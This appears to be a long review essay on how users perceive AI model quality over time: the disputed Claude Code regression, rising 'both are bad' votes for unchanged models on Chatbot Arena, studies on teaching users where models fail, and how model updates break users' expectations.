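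Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team suggested another cause in the same discussion. On 9 February, Anthropic had introduced "adaptive thinking", which lets the model adjust how long it reasons on each turn. The author said this was switched off too, but didn't say for which sessions.

The user's own work had also changed. The user ran one to three sessions at a time in February, and five to ten or more, spread over ten projects, by early March. The percentages in the table imply only about 1,160 edits in the first period, compared with more than 14,000 in each of the other two, so the early figures may come from a small and rather different set of tasks. This user's sessions clearly changed, but the logs aren't enough to determine how much of the change came from Claude.

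Some of the other measurements are weaker. Vanik wrote a script to catch Claude stopping early or avoiding responsibility, and reported that it fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. But each phrase in the script was a response to a specific incident, and the script seems not to have existed during the good period, so the count of zero before 8 March is not very informative. Vanik also found that the user wrote "great" about half as often and swore more. This could mean that Claude had got worse or that the user was more irritable. A Hacker News commenter whose own swearing had doubled raised the same two possibilities.

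The analysis was most wrong about motive. In early March, Anthropic began hiding Claude's reasoning from the session files, and the author accused the company of rationing reasoning according to demand and concealing the evidence. Cherny replied that the change affected only what users could see. Vanik's own estimates show that the reasoning had already become about two thirds shorter by late February, while it was still visible. Hiding the reasoning could have made the problem harder to investigate, but it isn't evidence of what caused the problem.

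The evidence for rationing by demand is also poor. Vanik compared the typical length of Claude's reasoning at different hours of the day. Before 8 March, the hour with the longest reasoning had 2.6 times the length of the hour with the shortest, and afterwards the ratio was 8.8. But the longest reasoning in the later period was at 1 a.m., an hour with only 13 samples. Without that hour and another with only 50 samples, the later ratio is also 2.6. Many users believed that Claude was worst during US working hours, but in the later period it reasoned for longer during those hours than in the evening and overnight.

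Anthropic's account may be incomplete too. *Thinking Depth Regression* quotes a later comment by Cherny about sessions from another user, who had already set effort to high. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, and Cherny suspected adaptive thinking was the cause. Anthropic's final report doesn't mention this. The suspicion may have proved wrong, or Anthropic may have left out a fourth problem.

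### What "on purpose" can mean

A user who says that Anthropic made Claude Code worse on purpose is partly right about the effort setting. The company changed it knowing from its tests that results would be slightly worse, because it thought faster answers were worth it. It also made the other two changes deliberately, but did not intend the harm they caused. None of this shows that the company secretly weakened Claude to save money, which is what many people mean by the accusation.

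Less reasoning costs a company less to provide. Anthropic's report gives shorter waits and more generous usage limits as the reasons for the lower effort, and doesn't mention the company's costs. Anthropic may have considered those too, but outsiders can't tell from the settings alone.

Anthropic is also reporting on itself, and a bug damages its reputation less than a plan to cut quality would. In 2025 it wrote, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." Outsiders cannot check a statement that broad. Its early notices can also understate a problem. Willison (2025) quotes one in which Anthropic wrote that the first bug had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, which is true of most of August but not very informative about an hour when the figure was 16%. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a page of status updates, shows that the company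 added another affected model on 12 September, five days before it declared the incident over.

Still, the reports are fairly credible about what went wrong, more so than about Anthropic's motives. They give dates and mechanisms that users can compare with their own logs, and they contain embarrassing admissions. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* notes that the company conceded it had taken too long to notice the 2025 problems.

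Ordinary cost savings can look suspicious to users. In July 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to all users, and traffic reached about twice its previous peak. The company then made the model more efficient to run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI优化GPT-5.6 Sol并放宽使用限额* (2026), a Chinese news report. Tibo Sottiaux of OpenAI's Codex team said the savings would let subscribers use the model about 10% more. OpenAI's announcement, as reported there, did not mention reducing the model's reasoning. Engineers can often make a model cheaper to run without noticeably changing its answers, so such a saving is not evidence of decline. Finding out whether the answers got worse would require comparing answers to the same questions from before and after the change.

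### Judging models that never changed

Chen and colleagues tested whether people judge models more harshly over time even when the models stay the same. They used votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models. The visitor can vote for either answer, call it a tie, or say that both are bad. The names appear only after the vote.

The researchers selected 1,260,967 votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, in which both models were frozen. Some of these models were dated versions that companies say they won't change, such as gpt-4-0613, and others were open models with fixed, public weights. The researchers excluded names such as "gemini-pro" that could later point to a newer model.

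They describe each vote with a simple threshold model. The voter sees two answers of perceived quality q_a and q_b and has a minimum standard, r. The voter rejects both answers if

max(q_a, q_b) < r

and otherwise prefers the better one. Here are six invented votes, with quality on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Stronger model's answer | Weaker model's answer | Vote when the standard is 5 | Vote when the standard is 7 |
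|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7 | Stronger | Stronger |
| 8 | 6 | Stronger | Stronger |
| 7 | 8 | Weaker | Weaker |
| 6 | 5 | Stronger | Both bad |
| 6 | 4 | Stronger | Both bad |
| 5 | 6 | Weaker | Both bad |

Raising the standard turns half the votes into "both are bad", but the stronger model still wins two thirds of the votes with a winner (four out of six before, two out of three after). Its share won't stay the same for every set of answers, because it depends on which comparisons drop out. But if voters had just become careless, its share would drift towards a half.

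To measure the change over time, the researchers fitted this equation:

both bad = α_p + β · months + error

Each pair of models p has its own starting level, α_p, so a pair of weak models doesn't distort the trend just by appearing more often in some months. The average monthly change for the same pair, β, was 1.71 percentage points (standard error 0.18). On average, voters rated both answers as bad in 17.1% of votes.

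A simpler comparison supports the same conclusion. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The figure of 1.71 may be a little high for a long-run rate. About 92% of the votes date from 2024, and a typical vote involved a pair on the site for only about two months. Among pairs that stayed for at least six months, the share rose 1.10 points a month. Month-by-month estimates put the share 17.8 points higher in August 2024 than in May 2023, or about 1.2 points a month. Any of these rates would still be a large change in how people judge an unchanged product.

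The ranking was much steadier. The stronger model won 66.7% of the votes that picked a winner, and this share showed no upward or downward trend in 2024. Within the margin of error, it could have changed by up to 1.9 points in either direction over those months, while "both are bad" rose by about 14 points. The ranking was less stable in 2023, when the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points. That fall is based on relatively few votes, but because of it, the steady ranking is well established only from about December 2023.

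Meanwhile, the models on the site had become much better. An average model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against an average one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet voters across the site rejected both answers about as often as before, 20.6% of the time in August 2024 compared with 19.4% at the start.

### Other explanations for the harsher votes

People might have started asking harder questions, companies might have altered how they ran the supposedly frozen models, or the website might have changed. Chen and colleagues checked for each of these possibilities by repeating the calculation on part of the data or with extra adjustments.

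| Test | Monthly rise in "both are bad" votes |
|---|---|
| Adjusting for the prompt's language, subject and difficulty | 1.63 points |
| Only easy English prompts with one answer | 1.30 |
| Only dated OpenAI and Anthropic models | 1.41 |
| Only open models with fixed weights | 2.12 |
| Only models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |
| Only changes between one update to the voting page and the next | 1.03 |

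All 28 versions of the calculation showed a rise, which was statistically significant in all but one. The exception used only prompts that many people had sent, which left too few votes for a precise estimate.

Harder questions remain the most plausible alternative explanation, because the data contain labels for the prompts but not their text. Requests for poems might have the same labels in both years but be much more ambitious in 2024. The researchers calculated that the estimated rise would still be about 1 point a month if a complete description of the prompts explained five times as much of the variation in votes as the labels do, and the unlabelled features had changed over time in a similar way to the labelled ones.

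The hidden instructions or settings used with a frozen model can also change, as they did for Claude Code in 2026. Such changes often affect the length of a model's answers. Of the 40 models the researchers checked, only eight had answers that stayed about the same length by their strict rule. Those eight still had a rise of 1.16 points, so altered settings are unlikely to be the whole explanation. They could be part of it, since that rise is smaller than the main estimate.

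### Pickier voters

Votes could also have become harsher because the voters changed, perhaps with enthusiasts coming first and sceptics joining later. To test this, Chen and colleagues compared each voter's earlier and later votes. Among the 24,508 voters seen over at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. When they compared only votes by the same person on the same two models, cast more than a month apart, it rose by 2.30, though with a wider margin of error because only 11,642 votes qualified.

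A "voter" here is a network address. Everyone in an office may share one, and a person who votes from home and from a phone may have two. This makes the result less certain, because a new, harsher user in the same household would look like one person becoming harsher. But this seems unlikely to have happened often enough, and always in the same direction, to produce the whole trend.

Later newcomers were also pickier than earlier ones. Among voters' first recorded votes, the share of "both are bad" rose by 1.25 percentage points for each later month of arrival. Because these were first votes, the voters hadn't learned to be harsh by voting on the site. They may have got used to better AI elsewhere, or later arrivals may have been more demanding to begin with.

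Voters didn't seem to become harsher right after seeing a stronger model. The researchers could check this because the site chose the models for each vote. The result fits their explanation that people's standards follow their experience of AI in general and rise gradually as the technology improves.

The data don't prove that explanation. They don't show which other AI tools people used, and the models on the site improved so steadily that the effect of their quality can't be separated from the effect of anything else that grew over the same months. Voters may also have kept the same standard but become better at spotting mistakes. That would be good news, because people who notice more errors are less likely to accept a wrong answer, whereas a higher standard might only make them more disappointed with good answers.

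These voters chose to compare chatbots, so they may have followed AI progress more closely than most people. The data end in August 2024, and standards may have risen faster or levelled off since then.

### Using a frozen model as a reference

Eighteen frozen models had enough votes for a separate test, and "both are bad" votes rose significantly for 17 of them. Anyone who tracked approval model by model would have wrongly concluded that almost every model was declining.

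Chen and colleagues removed most of this false decline by using the other frozen models as a reference. Suppose rejections of one model's pairs rise by 9 points in six months, while rejections of pairs of other frozen models rise by 8. The adjusted rise is 1 point. Across all 18 models, this adjustment reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Three models still had a significant rise, so the method isn't perfect.

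Without such a reference, the timing of complaints is only a rough clue. Users' standards seem to rise slowly, so a sudden wave of complaints is more likely to come from a real fault, as in August 2025. But dissatisfaction can also jump when the models haven't changed. On 7 August 2024, "both are bad" votes on frozen pairs rose by 8.7 points. A new top-rated model had just appeared, and the site's daily traffic had risen by about 30%.

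A user can make a similar comparison by saving some prompts and running them on both the current product and a dated version of the model, then judging the answers without knowing which is which. Saved answers from an earlier month also help, because the user can judge old and new answers by today's standard. The prompts should come from the user's own work, because an update can break a task they rely on even if it improves the product's average score.

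Comparing a product with its underlying model can also help locate a fault. In April 2026, Claude Code was performing badly while the same models still worked normally through the API. Giving both the same coding jobs could have shown that the problem lay in Claude Code, although the bug that erased old reasoning would have appeared only in sessions with a break of more than an hour. Someone who tested only the API would have found nothing wrong and might have dismissed the complaints.

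## Teaching users where a model fails

Most people learn where a tool fails only by using it, and they may not learn much this way, even if the errors follow a simple pattern. Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, studied this with players of Stall Catchers, an online game that helps Alzheimer's research. Players watch short videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and decide whether the blood is flowing or stalled.

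In the experiment, 58 players got advice from a simulated assistant that gave the right answer on 75% of the videos. For some players, its mistakes were split equally between flowing and stalled vessels. For the rest, nine in ten mistakes were on one kind of vessel. Players saw its advice on 40 videos, learning the right answer after each, and then on 40 more without the answers. The researchers then asked players which kind of vessel the assistant got wrong more often. The table shows the 52 replies.

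| Where the assistant made most of its mistakes | Players who said "stalled" | Players who said "equal" | Players who said "flowing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally on both | 3 | 12 | 4 |
| Stalled vessels | 4 | 11 | 2 |
| Flowing vessels | 1 | 10 | 5 |

Of the 33 players who said "equal", 12 were right. Among players whose assistant had a lopsided record, 21 said "equal" and only 9 named the correct kind. This is a bit like the belief in one general ability that Kelly and colleagues found with trivia questions, since in both cases people thought an AI was more uniform than it is. But the players had seen only ten mistakes with the answers revealed, and they were probably concentrating on the videos.

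Some players rejected bad advice without knowing the pattern. They overruled the assistant 68% of the time when its mistakes were mostly on flowing vessels, and 48% when its mistakes were mostly on stalled ones. Inkpen and colleagues attribute the difference to the players' own skill, since players were already better at recognising flowing vessels.

### From a list of errors to a lesson

If experience teaches users little about where a model fails, researchers can find the failure patterns and teach them to users. They collect the model's errors, find groups of tasks with high error rates, describe those groups in words, teach users the descriptions, and test whether the users have learned anything useful. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues automated most of these steps in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023).

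The researchers began with tasks that had known answers, and recorded how well the AI did, how well people did alone, and when people chose to use the AI's answer. A program then turned each task into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar pictures or texts close together. It searched for groups of similar tasks where people would make fewer mistakes if they changed when they relied on the AI. Suppose people accept the AI's answer on 100 pictures taken at night, and 40 of those answers are wrong. If people working alone would get only 25 wrong, the rule "ignore the AI on night pictures" prevents 15 mistakes. The program favoured groups where a rule would prevent many mistakes, but each group also had to be neither tiny nor huge and to support a consistent lesson about when to rely on the AI.

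To describe a group, a language model read 15 examples from inside it and 5 from outside. The program then searched for examples that the description handled badly, and the language model revised the description. One group consisted of empty highways at night, but the first description didn't mention that they were empty. After the program found a busy city street that resembled the description, the language model added that the highway was uncongested.

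In each lesson, the user attempted an example with the AI's answer on screen, then learned whether their own answer and the AI's were right. The user then saw the description of the group, advice to use or ignore the AI for that group, and how accurate people and the AI were on it. Users later repeated any lesson whose example they got wrong.

The descriptions matter because people are not very good at writing their own. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, participants had to work out the patterns from examples, and only half described them accurately. That half performed significantly better afterwards.

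### Traffic lights and exam questions

Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred pictures of roads, with help from an image-recognition system. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU with help from GPT-3.5.

| | Correct on road pictures | Correct on MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
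| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI, told on screen when to use it | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with AI, lessons and on-screen advice | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The lessons raised accuracy on the road pictures by 5.4 percentage points, a statistically significant gain, but it is less clear that the descriptions caused it. Another group practised on examples with feedback but no descriptions, and scored 80.4%. The 2.2-point gap between that group and the fully taught one could easily be due to chance, so practice may explain some of the gain.

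On MMLU, the lessons made no detectable difference. Mozannar and colleagues point to GPT-3.5's large advantage in accuracy over the participants. If GPT-3.5 is right 40% of the time in a subject, and a user who knows nothing about it guesses right 25% of the time, the user should still accept the AI's answer. Correctly teaching the user that the AI is weak in that subject therefore can't improve the user's score. GPT-3.5's explanations also sometimes included statements that it couldn't answer, so even untaught users had some warning.

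The comparison also made it somewhat harder to detect a benefit from the lessons, because everyone, including people in the "no lessons" group, had first read a card that taught them a little about the AI. For the road pictures, this card gave the AI's accuracy in several categories, such as 62% for pictures with one to four traffic lights and 90% for those with more than five.

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), 225 people detected fake reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds with help from an AI. Some participants saw a short note whenever an item belonged to a group on which the AI did badly, so they didn't have to remember a lesson or decide whether it applied. The notes could help people correct the AI's errors on those items and rely on it more for other items. The benefit depended on how obvious the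 errors already were and, again, on whether people could find the right answer once they knew the AI was wrong.

### Coverage and error ratio

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) investigated why the lessons had failed on MMLU. The model might have had no failure patterns worth teaching, the program might have described them badly, or the final test might have measured the wrong thing.

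They use two numbers to decide whether a pattern is worth teaching. Coverage is the share of the model's errors that fall within the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers within the pattern divided by the number of right ones.

coverage = wrong answers in the pattern / all wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the pattern / right answers in the pattern

An error ratio of 0.5 means one wrong answer for every two right ones, so one answer in three is wrong. In general, a ratio of r means that r/(1 + r) of the answers are wrong.

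Suppose a chatbot answers 200 questions for a small business and gets 40 wrong:

| Kind of question | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting days between dates | 15 | 15 | 37.5% | 1.00 |
| Converting units | 10 | 20 | 25% | 0.50 |
| Summarising emails | 8 | 72 | 20% | 0.11 |
| Reading Roman numerals | 2 | 1 | 5% | 2.00 |
| Everything else | 5 | 52 | 12.5% | 0.10 |

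Dates and units are worth teaching because a user who checks only those 60 answers will catch 25 of the 40 errors. This user doubts 62.5% of the wrong answers and 22% of the right ones, a discrimination of about 41 percentage points. Roman numerals have the highest error ratio but rarely come up. Summaries account for a fifth of the errors, but a user would have to check ten summaries to find one error. A pattern can also be too broad. "Any question from the business" has 100% coverage, but its error ratio is only 0.25, and it doesn't help the user choose what to check.

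The share of a model's errors that a lesson covers depends on what people ask. A lesson about unit conversion is useless to someone who never converts units, so teaching a failure pattern found in a benchmark may not help a particular user much.

Stringham and colleagues set the cut-off at an error ratio of 0.5 and looked for patterns among the existing labels in two question sets. MMLU labels each question by subject. MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school maths problems, labels each one by the skill it requires, such as adding fractions.

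| Model and questions | Patterns at or above the cut-off | Share of errors covered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, MMLU maths | 5 | 100% |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU health | 2 | 36.7% |
| GPT-3.5, MathCAMPS | 5 | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o, MathCAMPS | 1 | 11.2% |

So patterns worth teaching did exist, and a lack of them can't explain the earlier failure. But a user who learned GPT-4o's one pattern perfectly would still have no warning of 89% of its errors on these problems. Stringham and colleagues suggest a lower cut-off for very accurate models or for high-stakes work such as medical diagnosis. For example, a doctor would want to know if a model got 3% of all answers wrong but 10% of those about drug doses, even though the error ratio for drug doses would be only 0.11.

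The analysis also left out one MathCAMPS skill with 0% accuracy because its extreme error ratio would have skewed the results. This is a little odd, since "it always gets these wrong" would be the easiest lesson to remember.

### How well programs find the patterns

Stringham and colleagues next tested whether automatic methods could rediscover the patterns the team had found from the labels. Another language model, o3-mini, scored how closely the methods' descriptions matched the known patterns, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). Its scores agreed well with a human judge's. The averages below cover seven combinations of model and question set, or six for mapper graphs.

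| Method | How it works | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | GPT-4o reads the questions the model got wrong and lists what they have in common | 3.6 | 2.9–4.5 |
| Mapper graphs | A program links overlapping clusters of embeddings, and GPT-4o describes the clusters with the most errors | 3.2 | 1.7–4.5 |
| D5 | GPT-4o contrasts the questions the model got wrong with those it got right | 3.0 | 2.4–3.4 |
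| IntegrAI | Mozannar and colleagues' method | 2.9 | 2.4–3.1 |

Descriptions that scored 4 were generally detailed enough to teach, while those that scored 3 often left out something important. For abstract algebra, direct prompting produced a description that mentioned field extensions and cyclic groups, and it scored 4. IntegrAI's description scored 3. It referred to complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning, which could apply to almost any hard maths question. Vague descriptions like this may be one reason the MMLU lessons failed.

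The scores probably overstate how well all the methods work. A method earns credit for a description that matches a known pattern but loses none for describing false patterns, which could teach users to distrust good answers. The researchers also gave at least two of the methods, D5 and IntegrAI, the number of patterns to look for, which nobody would know in practice.

A program that searches through enough groups of questions will find some with high error rates by luck, so the patterns it finds may be false. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) introduces a check that compares the error rate on questions with some property, such as being long, to the error rate on the rest. The check then shuffles the labels "long" and "not long" among the questions to see how big a difference chance can produce. A pattern that passes must also hold up on a separate set of questions.

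The researchers tried the check on Claude Haiku 4.5. When the model had to trace a code through a series of linked tables, it failed 65% of the time on long chains and 7.5% of the time on short ones, and this pattern easily passed the check. On samples from two public benchmarks, a standard search method found groups with high error rates, but no pattern they tested passed.

The benchmarks may still have had patterns, since the samples contained only 150 and 115 questions. In simulations of the same size, the check detected a real difference of 10 percentage points less than 4% of the time. It reached an 80% detection rate only when the difference was roughly 36 to 47 points. Someone who decides after a few dozen answers that a chatbot is bad at long questions has far less evidence than these samples provided, and hasn't allowed for all the other patterns they might have noticed instead.

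Newer methods also try to separate one-off errors from recurring ones. *ProbeLLM* (2026), for example, searches for groups of failures with a common cause. But a well-supported pattern is useful only if people can apply it.

### Predicting failures after a lesson

Mozannar and colleagues judged their lessons by how many questions people answered correctly with the AI's help. Stringham and colleagues argue that this measure can miss successful teaching, since a person may correctly expect the AI to fail but still not know the answer. So they asked 20 people to predict the AI's failures instead.

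Participants saw 20 MMLU questions and said for each whether they would use the AI, would not use it, or were uncertain. They then studied Mozannar and colleagues' original lessons about GPT-3.5's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same 20 questions again.

Of the 20 participants, 18 did better the second time. The average improvement was 0.20 for people without a graduate-level background in computer science and 0.11 for the others, on a scale where 1 means every prediction was right. The effect size was 0.88, which researchers usually call large. The results varied a great deal by subject, though:

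| Kind of question | Accuracy before lessons | Accuracy after lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Matching none of the lessons | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| Sociology | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Elementary maths | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| High-school computer science | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Anatomy | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| High-school statistics | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Machine learning | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Moral scenarios | 0.64 | 0.12 |

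Stringham and colleagues count ten subjects with gains and four with losses, but one of the ten is the group of questions that matched no lesson, not a real subject. The lessons mentioned nearly all of the other nine by name.

The losses seem to have come from people applying the lessons too widely. One lesson was that the AI did well on questions related to sociology. Participants probably thought this covered moral scenarios, since they predicted failure on 16 of those questions before the lessons and only 3 afterwards. People seem to generalize from a lesson much as they do from a single answer.

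The fall in scores for statistics is more debatable. Participants became more doubtful about the AI's ability in statistics, probably because a lesson had taught them that it was weak at quantitative calculations, and they lost marks for this. But MMLU classes high-school statistics as maths, and GPT-3.5 got at least a third of the questions wrong in every maths subject, so the doubt was reasonable by Stringham and colleagues' own cut-off.

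The questions that matched no lesson are a bigger problem. The right response to these was apparently "uncertain", because the lessons didn't cover them. Nobody could have known this beforehand, so the rise from 0 to 0.63 shows that people learned what the lessons covered, not that they got better at predicting errors. Each participant seems to have had five such questions out of 20. If so, these alone would have raised the average score by about 0.16, as much as the typical gain in the whole study.

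Because the questions were the same before and after the lessons, some people may have improved simply by thinking about them again. There was no control group that read something irrelevant in between. Repetition can't easily explain why people's predictions improved so much on global facts but got much worse on moral scenarios, so the lessons clearly changed those predictions. But a test with new questions and a control group would give much stronger evidence that the predictions improved overall.

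The participants were also unusual. The researchers first tried an online recruitment site, but some people in the pilot gave nonsensical reasons and others misunderstood the task. Even after rewriting the instructions, the researchers trusted only two of six responses. They then recruited doctoral students in their own field and the students' friends, whom they could help with the instructions. People who know the researchers may try harder to learn what they are taught. The smaller gain among computer scientists suggests that the lessons could help ordinary users more, but only if those users can follow them.

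### General lessons about AI

Schools and employers are more likely to teach general facts about AI than how a particular model fails. Their training usually explains how language models work and warns that they make mistakes. Such training might make people more suspicious without helping them tell which answers are wrong.

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports a small experiment in which 36 Estonian high-school students received eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, half of which were wrong. Some students had first read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it well. The others had read only a short introduction.

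| | Accepted wrong answers | Rejected right answers | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short introduction | 55.9% | 19.1% | 25.0 points |
| Full text | 48.7% | 36.8% | 14.5 points |

The drop in accepted wrong answers could be due to chance, but the rise in rejected right answers was statistically significant. The last column, calculated from the other two, suggests that the text made students worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, though 36 students are too few to be sure. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, from the German research group TRR 318, reports something similar. When people classified images with help from an unreliable AI, telling them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

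A longer course with practice may do better. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop in which they discussed faulty answers and revised prompts. Two days later, the pupils solved science problems with a chatbot, using suggested prompts that sometimes left out important information. When pupils accepted one of these poor prompts, those from the workshop asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for other pupils. The workshop pupils were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answer was correct.

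Of these 2026 studies, this one comes closest to testing whether general training helps people recognise a chatbot's errors. But the pupils judged answers they had already seen, and many of the bad answers came from bad prompts rather than a weakness of the model. The workshop pupils were not significantly better at telling good prompts from poor ones. The researchers also assigned whole classes to the workshop by timetable, so the classes may have differed from the start.

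Other recent trials measured something else:

| Study | What people learned | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* | How to write prompts, with some participants learning about AI's tendency to agree with users | Quality of the AI's advice and of people's final decisions |
| *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) | Typical flaws in AI-generated pictures | Ability to tell real pictures from AI-generated ones |
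| *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) | How a language model learns, by playing the part of one | People's ratings of their own AI literacy and trust |
| *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026) | How to train a small language model | Explanations of why a model gives wrong answers |

The study of intelligence analysts gives the most encouraging evidence for teaching specific failure patterns. After learning about five categories of flaw, analysts became better at telling real pictures from generated ones, and did not simply call more pictures fake. Koyuturk and colleagues also had some success with a specific failure. After they trained users, the AI repeated the users' mistakes back to them less often, though it didn't stop.

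Self-ratings are weaker evidence. In Clerc and colleagues' study, pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI did not predict how they used the chatbot or how well they did. After training a small model, 38% of students blamed bad output on the training data, up from 13% before, but being better able to explain errors doesn't necessarily help people predict them.

None of these trials asked people to predict, before seeing an answer, where a current model would fail. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests that AI literacy courses could include plain reports of how a model is expected to behave, to correct how people generalize from one answer to another. A trial could test whether such reports improve people's predictions.

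### When the model changes

A lesson about one model may be wrong about its successor. No trial seems to have taught people a model's failure patterns and then tested them on an updated version, but the MathCAMPS results give some idea of what would happen. GPT-3.5 had five patterns at or above the cut-off and GPT-4o had one, so if a user learned all five and then switched to GPT-4o, at least four of the lessons would no longer meet the standard for teaching. The user would waste time checking answers that had become more reliable and might miss any new weakness.

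Cabrera and colleagues suggest that developers rerun their analysis after each model update and give users new descriptions. Computers can do much of the analysis, but users still have to unlearn the old lessons. Participants in Stringham and colleagues' study needed up to 75 minutes to complete the lessons and tests for one model. Short notes beside the affected answers, as in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment, would be easier to replace, but a program would have to recognise which answers they applied to.

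Developers could fix a failure pattern once they find it, but Cabrera and colleagues argue that this may require a lot of expensive new data, and that repairing one weakness can create others. They therefore see descriptions of failures as a way for people to work with an imperfect system in the meantime. For chatbots, these descriptions may be useful only briefly. Stringham and colleagues' study of lessons about GPT-3.5 came out in December 2025, when hardly anyone still had a reason to use that model.

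## Changing models so that their failures are easier to predict

Users need time to learn where a model fails, and what they learn may no longer hold after the next release. Instead of trying to correct users' beliefs, developers could change the model so that its errors occur where people already expect them or can easily learn to expect them. The obvious drawback is that this leaves less effort for removing errors.

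### Errors that people can learn

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call the division between the tasks a system gets right and those it gets wrong its "error boundary". To find out which boundaries people can learn, they had online workers play an assembly-line game in which a simulated assistant called Marvin labelled objects of various shapes, colours and sizes as defective or not. Workers could accept Marvin's label or press a button that supplied the right answer. Accepting earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong, while pressing the button earned nothing. A random rule determined which objects were defective, so workers could make money only by learning when Marvin failed.

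People can be slow to learn even a simple failure pattern. Marvin failed on every small circle and on nothing else. One worker lost money on a small red circle and began to avoid those, then lost money on small blue ones. The worker saw about 45 objects before reliably avoiding small circles of every colour.

Workers earned less when Marvin failed on two kinds of object, such as red squares and small circles, than when it failed on one. They also generally earned less when each object had more visible features, because more features allow more possible failure patterns. This suggests that chatbot failures are harder for users to predict, since a typed question has far more features than a coloured shape.

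The consistency of Marvin's errors also mattered. If Marvin was always right outside the pattern, workers gradually learned when to accept its advice, even when it was sometimes right inside the pattern. But if it also failed on 15% of the objects outside the pattern, the share of workers making the best choice stayed close to 50%. The payments may partly explain this, because accepting Marvin's advice outside the pattern then earned an average of only 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), so workers had little reason to find out where it was safe. The researchers also discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove careless ones, which probably removed some who had tried and failed to learn.

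Bansal and colleagues conclude that developers should sometimes accept slightly lower accuracy if people can learn to predict the model's errors. The game's payments show when this makes sense. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and makes random errors, while another is right 85% of the time and makes errors only on one kind of object. A user who doesn't know the second model's error pattern accepts all its answers.

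| Average earnings per object | 90% accurate, random errors | 85% accurate, errors of one kind |
|---|---|---|
| User doesn't know the pattern | 2.0 cents | 1.0 cent |
| User knows the pattern | 2.0 cents | 3.4 cents |

The less accurate model is better only after the user has learned its pattern of failures, which someone who uses it twice a month may never do.

### Updates that add new errors

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a companion paper by the same team, describes what happened when Marvin changed after workers had got used to it. Every update made Marvin more accurate. For some workers, the update only removed errors, so that Marvin now failed on small blue squares instead of all blue squares. These workers and Marvin did better together. For others, the update also introduced errors on objects that Marvin had previously got right. These workers had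 learned to trust Marvin on those objects, and their results got worse.

People may be slow to notice such a change. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites an experiment in which users often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that users take longer to correct their mental models when nobody explains what an update changed.

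The team measures how well an update preserves users' expectations with a compatibility score:

compatibility = questions both versions get right / questions the old version got right

A score of 100% means the new version still gets right every question the old version got right. A small gain in overall accuracy can hide losses on those questions, as it did in one real update. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tested small models from two generations of Qwen, an open model family from China, on 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The counts for questions the old version got wrong are calculated from the reported change in accuracy.

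| | Qwen 3 right | Qwen 3 wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 right | 880 | 365 | 1,245 |
| Qwen 2.5 wrong | about 428 | about 1,327 | 1,755 |

Accuracy rose by 2.1 percentage points, but the compatibility score was only 71% (880/1,245). A user who had learned which questions Qwen 2.5 could answer would have been wrong about nearly three in ten of them after the update. For example, the old version correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but the new one chose the howler monkey.

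The same update did much less damage on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Qwen 3 failed on only 31 of the 1,196 problems that Qwen 2.5 had got right, a score of 97%. Both versions were very accurate on GSM8K, so few new errors were possible. On MMLU-Pro, both were wrong more often than right, and some of Qwen 2.5's right answers were probably lucky guesses that it couldn't have repeated either.

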